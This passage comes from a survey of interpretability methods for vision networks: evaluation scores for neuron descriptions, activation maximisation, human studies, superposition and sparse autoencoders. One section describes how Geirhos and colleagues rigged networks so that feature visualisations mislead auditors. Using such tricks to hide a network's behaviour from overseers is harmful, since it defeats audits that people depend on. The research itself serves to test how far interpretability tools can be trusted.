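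The test works well on output units. In four networks, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. For 50 units in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks, average AUCs were 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN's descriptions, 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect's, and 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT's. INVERT has an advantage here because it picks the label with the highest AUC on labelled images, and the test uses the same kind of score.

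MILAN did poorly on this test even though its descriptions agree well with people's. One reason may be that a description can fit 15 images without fitting the unit. Another is that MILAN often produces vague phrases such as "white areas", which an image generator can't draw reliably. A low score can therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that the generator drew it badly. This may also partly explain why all the methods scored lower in early layers, where many patterns are hard to put into words.

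A researcher can also test a description by removing the concept from a real photograph. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to refine descriptions over several rounds, gives some examples. When an image-editing model removed a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, the activation of the unit with the matching description fell almost to zero in each case. This is good evidence that the units depended on something in the edited areas, though the edits could also have removed smoke or other details near the object.

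### Scores that miss bad descriptions

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 such scores. They begin with a unit that fires only for pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table shows how three scores rate four possible descriptions:

| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit ("recall") | Share of fitting pictures that activate ("precision") | IoU |
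|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot tell "pet" from "animal", which is too general, and precision cannot tell "pet" from "dog", which is too specific. Only IoU singles out the right answer. (Recall here is what Zhou and colleagues called precision in their crowd study. The names swap depending on whether the description predicts the unit or the unit predicts the description.)

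Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this into two sanity checks. The missing labels test takes the best available concept for a unit and deletes half of its labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too general. A good score should fall both times. They ran the checks on hidden units, output units and other units with known concepts, in both vision and language models, and also on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall noticeably for more than 90 per cent of units in every version of the test. The table gives the results for real units:

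| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC, predicting the unit from the concept | 95% | 59% |
| AUC, predicting the concept from the unit | 53% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation, half top images and half random | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all images | 99% | 100% |
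| IoU | 94% | 100% |

Only five scores passed: ordinary correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 images show a lamp, and a unit has a value of 1 for those ten and 0 for the rest. If we delete five of the ten labels, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the other 9,995 images still match. The mean activation difference, here without dividing by the standard deviation, also falls only to about 0.9995, because the five labelled lamps still average 1 and the five unlabelled ones barely raise the average of the rest. IoU falls to 5/10, or 0.5. Adding ten wrong labels instead also halves the IoU, to 10/20, but the AUC for predicting the unit from the concept falls only to about 0.9995.

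Tests that show people only the top images measure recall, so they cannot detect a description that is too general. Most studies in which people judged descriptions have this problem, including the one for Describe-and-Dissect. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng know of no human study that used a score that passes their sanity checks. The main obstacle is cost, because people would have to label many images that do not show the concept.

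Mixing top images with random ones does not solve the problem, because the top images are still heavily over-represented.

Tests with generated images tend to have the opposite weakness. *CoSy* uses two scores, the AUC for predicting the concept from the unit's activation and the mean difference in activation, and MAIA's evaluation uses a variant of the second. If a unit responds to all cats, pictures of black cats will activate it strongly, so "black cat" gets a high score. A stricter score would not help by itself, because the control photographs may include unlabelled cats, and then even the correct description would lose points. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two.

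They also checked, mostly for output units, how reliably each score ranks correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation did best, which supports using simulation as a test, provided the sample of images is fair. But hidden units may behave differently, and passing the sanity checks does not prove that a score is good.

### Select, hypothesize and verify

Ji and colleagues raise a different objection to top-activating images. Every unit has some, even one that responds to nothing in particular, and a model that has to describe them will produce a description anyway. Their method, SIEVE, can therefore reject both units and descriptions.

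SIEVE first keeps only the units whose 99th-percentile activation is more than 10 times their median activation. For each remaining unit, it takes the 20 images with the highest activations, crops them to the most active region and groups similar crops together. CLIP then picks two concepts for each group, so a unit that responds to several patterns can get several descriptions. To check each concept, SIEVE generates images of it and calculates the activation rate, which is the share of generated images that activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the original images do. For one unit in a ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, although both concepts came from images that activated the unit strongly.

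In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE's average activation rate was 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 for CLIP-Dissect, 51.5 for Describe-and-Dissect and 46.1 for MILAN. But SIEVE discards every concept below the initial average and recalculates the average from the rest, which necessarily raises it. Without this step, its rate was 72.9 per cent, which is a fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's but still leaves out the units that SIEVE rejected at the start.

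SIEVE seems to be better at rejecting bad descriptions than at finding good ones. On output units, where the correct names are known, its labels were hardly closer to those names than CLIP-Dissect's (similarity of 0.791 versus 0.787). The activation rate is also a form of precision, so it does not penalise descriptions that are too specific.

The test also depends on the image generator. In a network trained on satellite photographs, which look very different from typical generated pictures, SIEVE's rate fell to 75.5 per cent and CLIP-Dissect's to 43.2 per cent.

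SIEVE also still builds its descriptions from 20 strongly activating images. This leaves the weaker activations undescribed, though they account for most of a unit's effect in Oikarinen and Weng's measurements. Ji and colleagues defend the choice by arguing, perhaps rightly, that weak activations can be ambiguous.

### The same test on models of monkey neurons

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied the generate-and-test approach to neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex: V1, an early stage, and V4, a middle one. They used "digital twins", networks trained to predict the recorded responses of real neurons. For each of 438 V1 and 205 V4 neurons, a language model summarised detailed captions of the 15 images with the highest predicted responses, and an image generator drew new pictures from the summary. Lad and colleagues then shifted, rotated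 and resized the pictures to suit the neuron. In both areas, the best picture's predicted response exceeded the 95th percentile of responses to natural images for 96.1 per cent of neurons, compared with 8 to 9 per cent for random images adjusted in the same way. When the pictures were drawn from descriptions of what suppresses a neuron, responses fell below the 5th percentile for 97.6 per cent of the neurons tested in V4 but only 56.6 per cent in V1, perhaps because exact angles and spacings are hard to express in words. Lad and colleagues have not yet shown the pictures to monkeys, and they included only neurons that the digital twins predicted well. The test is also easier to pass because it counts only the best picture, not the average.

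## Images synthesised to excite a unit, and tests of whether they help people

Nearly all the methods so far start from photographs that excite a unit. Activation maximisation needs no photographs and instead synthesises an image, searching for the input that makes the unit fire as strongly as possible. The result, known as a feature visualisation, is meant to show what the unit responds to. It might also separate what excites the unit from the things that usually appear with it. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that excite it most will mostly show whole dogs, but the search could produce an eye on its own.

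The method dates from 2009, when Erhan and colleagues used it on handwritten digits. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus instead traced a unit's strong response to a real photograph back to the pixels that produced it, so each of their pictures depends on one photograph.

### One run of the search

The aim is to find the image x with the highest value of

```
a(x) − λ · R(x)
```

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, usually averaged over its feature map, R(x) is a penalty that is large for unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. One common penalty is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A typical run goes as follows:

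1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Shift, rotate or resize it slightly at random.
3. Run it through the network and compute a(x) − λ · R(x).
4. Run the backward pass to get the derivative of this score with respect to every pixel. For a(x), this is the same calculation as for an effective receptive field.
5. Smooth the derivatives if necessary, then change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score.
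6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, usually hundreds of times.

The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

### Why the search produces noise

Without a penalty, the search usually ends in fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing to a person. The 2 × 2 edge filter from the opening example shows one reason. Below are two 4 × 4 images, with the sum of the filter's feature map after ReLU and the total variation of each image:

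```
                     stripes     one edge
                     0 1 0 1     0 0 1 1
                     0 1 0 1     0 0 1 1
                     0 1 0 1     0 0 1 1
                     0 1 0 1     0 0 1 1

feature map sum        12           6
total variation        12           4
score with λ = 1        0           2
```

Fine stripes excite this edge-detecting filter twice as much as a single edge does, because they fit more edges into the same space. Subtracting the total variation makes the single edge score higher, but this depends on the penalty's weight, λ. With λ = ½, the stripes score higher again, 6 to 4, and with λ = 2, a blank image scores higher than both. The synthesised image therefore depends on the researcher's choice of penalty as well as on the unit.

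Another reason is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If changing each value by 0.01 raises the unit's activation by only 0.0001, changing all of them raises it by about 15, though nobody would see the difference.

Strides make the noise worse because the search follows the gradient and copies its checkerboard pattern into the image. Kim and colleagues saw the same kind of pattern in effective receptive fields. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, note that every convolutional block adds to it. They applied the method to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and got only noise unless they started from an image it had generated.

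### What each remedy changes

Jitter is the random shifting in step 2. Over many shifts, the search favours patterns that still excite the unit after moving by a pixel or two, such as an eye, over noise that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels. Small rotations and changes of size have a similar effect.

Blurring the derivatives in step 5 averages out differences between neighbouring pixels, so only broad shapes can form. Szokalski and Modrzejewski gradually reduce the blur during the run, which lets coarse shapes form first and adds fine detail near the end.

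Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, so the search can also adjust each wave's magnitude (its strength) and phase (where its peaks lie) instead of adjusting pixels. Taking smaller steps for high frequencies steers the search towards smooth images. The highest-scoring images stay the same, but the score usually has many local maxima, and the step sizes affect which one the search reaches.

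In 2023, Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), which fixes all the magnitudes at those of a typical photograph and lets the search change only the phases. The image therefore keeps an ordinary amount of fine detail however long the search runs, but the search can still fill it with copies of the same pattern. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that MACO's images are often repetitive and hard to interpret.

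Their own method, VITAL, looks for an image that produces the same distribution of activations inside the network as real images do, rather than the highest activation. For a hidden unit, the real images are crops of the photographs that excite it most. Suppose one channel in an earlier layer has the values 7, 0, 6 and 8 at four positions in the synthesised image, and 0, 1, 2 and 8 in the real ones. VITAL pairs the values by rank: 8 with 8, 7 with 2, 6 with 1, and 0 with 0. The mean squared difference is (0 + 25 + 25 + 0)/4 = 12.5. To reduce it, the search has to weaken two of the three strong responses, so a pattern that appears once in real images does not appear three times in the synthetic one.

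Matching alone would also copy whatever surrounds the pattern, such as the grass around an animal. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit before matching. It calculates relevance by tracing the unit's value backwards through the network.

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on output units. The ResNet-50 they studied assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29.4 per cent of MACO's. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, recognised 66.6 per cent of VITAL's images, 12.9 per cent of MACO's and 69.1 per cent of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also led to descriptions closer to the correct class name.

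The evidence for hidden units is weaker. Participants rated how well each synthesised image matched photographs that excite the unit, but VITAL makes its images from the statistics of such photographs, so some of the match comes from how the images are made. This also makes the method much less independent of photographs. If all the top photographs for a unit that responds to eyes show whole dogs, only the relevance weights can keep the rest of the dog out of the synthesised image.

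*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a small, blinded pilot study from 2026 of a newer method, EnergyDPS. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly sets of four images showed a common theme for each of 100 features from a sparse autoencoder. EnergyDPS scored higher than MACO, but the ratings did not measure whether the theme was the right one for the feature.

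Networks trained on specialist images can be even harder to explain. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) found that simple activation maximisation gave too little insight into networks trained on medical scans. Their accuracy could rise while the synthesised images became harder to interpret.

### Networks altered to give false pictures

A synthesised image can be clear and still mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that a unit's synthesised image had nothing to do with its response to photographs. They started with two output units of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), one for feathers, F, and one for doughnuts, D. They then trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, and connected them roughly like this, where k is a large number:

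```
B = ReLU(D − k·E)
C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C
```

Suppose k is 100. For a photograph of feathers with F = 8, E is 1, so B is 0 and A = C = 8. For a photograph of a doughnut, F is 0 and the large k keeps B at 0, so A is also 0. A therefore looks like a feather unit when tested with photographs. But activation maximisation starts from noise, where E is 0. There, C is 0 and A equals D, so the gradient comes only from D, the doughnut unit, and the search produces an image of a doughnut.

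Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer, and could make the image synthesised for one unit look like another unit's image or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Their second trick needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that output zero unless excitation exceeds the range that ordinary images produce. In a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units of a hidden layer almost the same synthesised image without changing the network's accuracy.

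These tricks require access to the network, and Geirhos and colleagues say such an attack may rarely be plausible. An attack would matter if a company wanted to hide something from an outside auditor who relied on synthesised images. The experiments also show that a network can, in principle, process synthesised images separately from photographs.

To see whether ordinary networks do something similar, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations in an unaltered Inception-V1. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce, rescaled so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two of different classes score 0. If a synthesised image of a cat shows what the network responds to in real cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. But the score between synthesised images and photographs of the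 same class was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

### What the formal result rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether perfect synthesised images would be enough to predict a unit's response to any other image. They assumed that the search finds the images that give the unit's highest and lowest activations, along with those two values.

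For most kinds of function, knowing which inputs give the lowest and highest responses is not enough to predict the responses in between. For example, a unit with a single input x between 0 and 1 could compute x¹⁰ or 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰. Both functions have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = ½ the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. Someone who knows only the extremes cannot tell whether the response at x = ½ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

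The table shows what the two extremes allow one to predict, depending on what one already knows about the unit:

| Known about the unit's function | Exact or approximate response | Nearer the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even a trained one | No | No |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or is convex | No | No |
| There is a known limit on how fast it changes | No | Only if the limit is low |
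| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

With two inputs, even a linear unit (which may include a constant term) is ambiguous, because the picture shows that both inputs matter but not how much each one does. For example, a unit with weights 0.9 and 0.1 reaches its maximum of 1 when both inputs are 1 and its minimum of 0 when both are 0, and so does a unit with weights 0.1 and 0.9. But if only the first input is 1, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

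For most of these classes, according to the theorem, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the maximum and the minimum.

### Replies to the stress tests

The theorem shows that for any unit there is another possible unit with the same extremes and very different responses elsewhere, but not that training is likely to produce it. The argument also applies to a unit's top photographs, which show only where its activation is highest, so it is no reason to prefer photographs to synthesised images.

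The comparison of activations uses real networks, but it has limits too. It covers only output units and one way of synthesising images. It also compares whole layers, so I would expect some difference simply because a synthesised image without a normal background will activate many units unrelated to cats differently than a photograph does. Still, a score near 0 through two thirds of the network is hard to reconcile with the claim that the images show how the network processes photographs.

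VITAL is arguably a partial answer, because it matches activations in several layers to those of real images. When Görgün and colleagues plotted activations from the second-to-last layer for five breeds of dog, VITAL's images fell among the photographs of the right breed. Images from the older frequency-based method all fell at a single point away from the photographs. But that layer is near the end of the network, where Geirhos and colleagues also found higher similarity.

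Synthesised images can also reveal a pattern that is hard to see in photographs. For one feature that Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied in Stable Diffusion, the top images had no object or texture in common, but the synthesised ones consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The top images turned out to share this diagonal composition.

Geirhos and colleagues call synthesised images useful for exploration but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They recommend combining them with real images, although they note that a unit's top photographs can also be manipulated.

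### Do the images help people predict a unit?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthesised images help people predict what excites a unit. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a unit of Inception-V1 and nine that excited it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit more. The references were either synthesised images or photographs.

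In the first experiment, with ten people, accuracy was 82 per cent with synthesised references and 92 per cent with photographs. Without references it was close to chance, 50 per cent. People also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was larger, with accuracy of 72 per cent for synthesised references and 91 per cent for photographs. Experts did no better than other participants, and units that looked especially clear gave only slightly better results than random ones.

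So the synthesised images carry information about hidden units, but less than a simple set of examples. One objection is that photographic references have an unfair advantage because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units respond to natural images. This is a fair reply, but the task doesn't test the supposed advantage of synthesised images, which is that they separate what excites a unit from what usually appears with it.

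Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether synthesised images help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy that they thought excited the unit more. If synthesised images show, for example, that a unit responds to a dog's eye and not to the whole head, they should help people choose.

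The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers. The main comparison covers 250 who passed the quality checks, 50 for each type of reference:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the key region | 66–67% |

Two of the researchers also did the task, with similar results. Synthesised images helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs. People were right 60 per cent of the time without references, so they can sometimes guess which part of a photograph matters. The best references raised that figure by only about eight points.

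### Are units clearer in larger networks?

A larger network has more units, so each unit might respond to fewer different patterns. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the same two-choice task as Borowski and colleagues. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

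With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 per cent for all nine networks, and none did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The newest types, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse. Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs in every network tested with them. The researchers did not synthesise images for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to do so.

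Part of the gap for synthesised images may come from the method's settings, which earlier researchers had tuned mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images for each network, but could not revisit every choice. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes (small pixel changes meant to fool a network) gave much better synthesised images than an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the explanation of noise above, because such a network has fewer invisible patterns for the search to exploit.

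### Replacing the human judge

Testing every unit with people would be too slow and expensive, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces them with a program that does the same two-choice task. The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people.

Call the photograph that excites the unit q⁺ and the other one q⁻. The program computes the average similarity, s, of each to the strongly exciting references, E⁺, and to the weakly exciting ones, E⁻. It then calculates

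```
difference = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]
```

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.7 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.4 and 0.5. Subtracting the weak similarity from the strong one gives 0.4 for q⁺ and −0.1 for q⁻, a difference of 0.5. An S-shaped function turns this difference into a probability of the right answer, which is ½ when the difference is zero and rises as the difference increases. The average probability over 20 tasks is the unit's machine interpretability score.

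The score agrees well with people's answers in the nine-network study. The correlation was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human data limits it to about 0.82. The researchers used only 5 per cent of the human-rated units to set the steepness of the S-shaped function. They also used the score to pick the 42 clearest and 42 least clear units in each of two networks, all from units that people had not judged before. As predicted, 236 new participants were more accurate on the clearest units than on random ones, and less accurate on the least clear units.

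Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to have lower scores (correlation about −0.5). Networks differed mostly in their least clear units, since the clearest units scored about 0.95 in every network.

They also tracked the average score of a ResNet-50 during training. It was above ½ even before training began, apparently because many of the network's random units responded to colour. The score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined as accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the network learns simple patterns such as colours first and later replaces them with more complex ones. The score before training also shows that a unit can score well because its strongest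 images look alike, even if it has learned nothing.

### A later check of the two-choice task

A person can get the right answer in this task either by seeing that one photograph resembles the strongly exciting references or by ruling out the other because it resembles the weakly exciting ones. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much the second method contributes. They replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what excites it, so accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent.

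The new baseline was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50, with 62 participants, and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, with 46. The original scores were 83 and 80 per cent. ResNet-50 is therefore 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 27, so the transformer ranks higher on this measure.

This casts doubt on small differences between networks. The reversal is less certain, because people with good references may be able to both rule out the wrong photograph and recognise the right one. If so, subtracting the whole baseline would take away too much. Colin and colleagues did not test the automated score, but its formula also gives a higher score when the wrong photograph resembles the weak references, so it probably has the same problem.

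In their alternative test, people look at a feature's top photographs, heat maps and a MACO image, then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph, so there is no wrong photograph to rule out. Other participants describe the feature in words. The study included 377 people and six vision transformers, and used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. On a scale where 50 is chance, clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, though those descriptions agreed least with one another. Models that performed better on vision tasks did not tend to have clearer features, which agrees with the nine-network study, but six models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

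### Beyond the most extreme responses

The automated test takes a unit's references and test photographs from the 200 images that excite it most and the 200 that excite it least, together roughly 0.03 per cent of ImageNet's training images. Oikarinen and Weng found that a unit's top images account for only a small part of its total effect on the network.

People can also choose correctly between two extremes for the wrong reason. If one photograph shows a lit lamp and the other an empty beach, they will choose correctly whether they think the unit responds to lamps, bedrooms or bright spots. To separate these ideas, the task would need more similar images, like those an agent such as MAIA can generate. In the nine-network study, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used photographs that produced less extreme activations.

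A polysemantic unit can also pass the test. If it responds to both cats and cars, and the reference images include both, people can match a new photograph of a car to the reference cars without finding anything that cats and cars have in common.

In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) chose ten units in a version of CLIP for their high selectivity. All ten separated their concept from other images almost perfectly, so they had little room to differ on that measure. They differed more on a score that combined selectivity with how much the network's output changed when Bocini switched the unit off or doubled it, how stable the unit was under added noise, and how often people recognised the concept in images that excited it.

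## Comparing single units with other directions in the same layer

All these tests focus on explaining single units. But a researcher can also study a direction, which is a weighted combination of the activations in a layer, such as 0.6 × unit a + 0.8 × unit b. A single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. A direction also gives one number per image, which is all that the checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* require, so most methods for explaining units work for directions too. Units are much easier to interpret than random directions, but some carefully chosen directions are even easier to interpret than units.

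### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, claimed that single units are no more meaningful than random directions in the same layer. They compared the images that activate a unit most with the images that have the highest values along a random direction. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole rather than in its units.

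The evidence for this was a few rows of pictures, which the researchers judged by eye. They did not count how many directions looked meaningful or ask anyone else to name the patterns. Some resemblance is also to be expected, because images with high values along the same direction share something in their activations, and there are only ten handwritten digits.

### Rotating the units of AlexNet

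Bau and colleagues tested the claim by counting concept detectors before and after a random rotation. They used the 256 units of conv5 in AlexNet, trained on Places. A rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256, but keeps all distances and angles between activation vectors, so a later layer can undo it exactly:

```
original network:   output = g(f(x))
rotated network:    r = Q·f(x)
                    output = g(Qᵀ·r) = g(f(x))
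```

Here f stands for the layers up to conv5, g for the rest of the network, Q for the rotation and Qᵀ for its inverse. For every image, both networks output the same label, so the rotated layer is as useful for classification as the original.

The number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent, whereas it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as units. Partial rotations also reduced it, and larger rotations reduced it more. In the longer account, Zhou and colleagues report a significant drop in both networks they tested. These results are strong evidence against the 2013 claim, at least for concepts that Broden labels. They also show that a layer can be good for classification without having interpretable units.

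The two studies are partly compatible. A fifth of the detectors remained after the rotation, so some random directions match a concept, and Szegedy and colleagues may have shown some of these. They also looked only at the images with the highest activations, while Network Dissection uses the top 0.5 per cent of all positions.

### Why a ReLU favours the unit axes

The training loss has no term specific to single units, so something else must make them special. This is probably the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, asked which changes to a layer's axes, made by a matrix A before the ReLU, can be reproduced by some matrix B after it.

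Reordering the units works, and so does multiplying a unit by a positive number, since ReLU(2x) = 2 × ReLU(x). Godfrey and colleagues prove that only combinations of these two work. A small example shows why a rotation fails. Suppose A turns (x, y) into (x − y, x + y), which rotates it by 45 degrees and stretches it a little:

```
values before the ReLU      (1, −1)     (1, −2)
ReLU alone                  (1, 0)      (1, 0)
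rotation, then ReLU         (2, 0)      (3, 0)
```

If a ReLU gives the same output for two different inputs, no later matrix can separate them. What a ReLU discards depends on where the axes are. If a feature lies along an axis, the ReLU can remove its negative values without affecting other features, which can lead training to align features with the axes.

Godfrey and colleagues then repeated the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. As the rotation increased, the share of interpretable units fell in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of each residual block. The share rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point. The modified ResNet-50 is the best evidence that the ReLU is responsible for the fall, because it is otherwise so similar to the original. But both networks without the ReLU had far fewer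 interpretable units to begin with, so their share had less room to fall.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture makes special in this way. By their account, the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks have a privileged basis but the token vectors passed between blocks do not, so there is no particular reason to expect single entries of a token vector to mean anything.

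### Three features in two units

A privileged basis encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee it, and many units are polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer has only two units, a and b, but the network needs to recognise lamps, dogs and cars. It can store a lamp as (1, 0), a dog as (0, 1) and a car as (1, 1). Three units in the next layer can then try to recover the objects:

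| Image contains | a | b | Lamp: ReLU(a − b) | Dog: ReLU(b − a) | Car: ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both units are polysemantic, since a responds to lamps and cars and b to dogs and cars. The next layer still identifies each object correctly when it appears alone, and the direction a − b is a clean lamp detector even though neither unit is. The last row shows the drawback, which Elhage and colleagues call interference, because a lamp and a dog together produce the same activations as a car.

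How much this matters depends on how often the objects appear together. If each of three objects appears independently in 1 per cent of images, two or more appear together in about 3 images in 10,000. If each appears independently in half the images, two or more appear together in half of all images, so superposition works better for rare features.

Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in small trained networks. They gave a network five features of differing importance but only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A layer with hundreds of dimensions has room for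 far more directions that are almost at right angles and so interfere little with one another. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks.

A layer can have polysemantic units without superposition. If it had two units and two features, and each feature used both units in different proportions, both units would be polysemantic even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats polysemanticity and superposition as related but distinct, with superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic units.

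### How to train a sparse autoencoder

If a layer does store features as overlapping directions, a sparse autoencoder may be able to find them. It takes a layer's activation vector v, turns it into a longer list of feature activations z, and tries to rebuild v from that list:

```
z  = ReLU(W₁·(v − b))
v′ = W₂·z + b
loss = |v − v′|² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + ...)
```

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offset b, while the original network stays fixed. It requires no labels. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and the columns form the dictionary. The first term of the loss measures reconstruction error. The second penalises activity so that only a few features are active at a time, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

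The two-unit layer shows how the penalty can lead the autoencoder to a third direction. Adding one lamp feature and one dog feature rebuilds the vector (1, 1) exactly, with a total activity of 2. If the dictionary also has a car feature of length 1, pointing halfway between the other two, that feature alone rebuilds the vector exactly with an activity of 1.41, so the penalty is lower. But the autoencoder would also use the car feature for a picture of a lamp and a dog, because the layer's activations are identical.

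TopK autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero. Matryoshka autoencoders arrange the features in nested groups, and each group has to rebuild the vector on its own.

### Missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had units. The training data came from 10 positions in each ImageNet photograph. Gorton sampled strongly active positions more often because most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce weak activations.

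Earlier researchers had studied units in this network that each detect curves at a particular angle, but some angles had no unit. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many angles and radii. Some dictionary features closely matched the known units, and others responded to curves at the missing angles. The network apparently represented these curves with combinations of units, so studying one unit at a time would not have revealed them.

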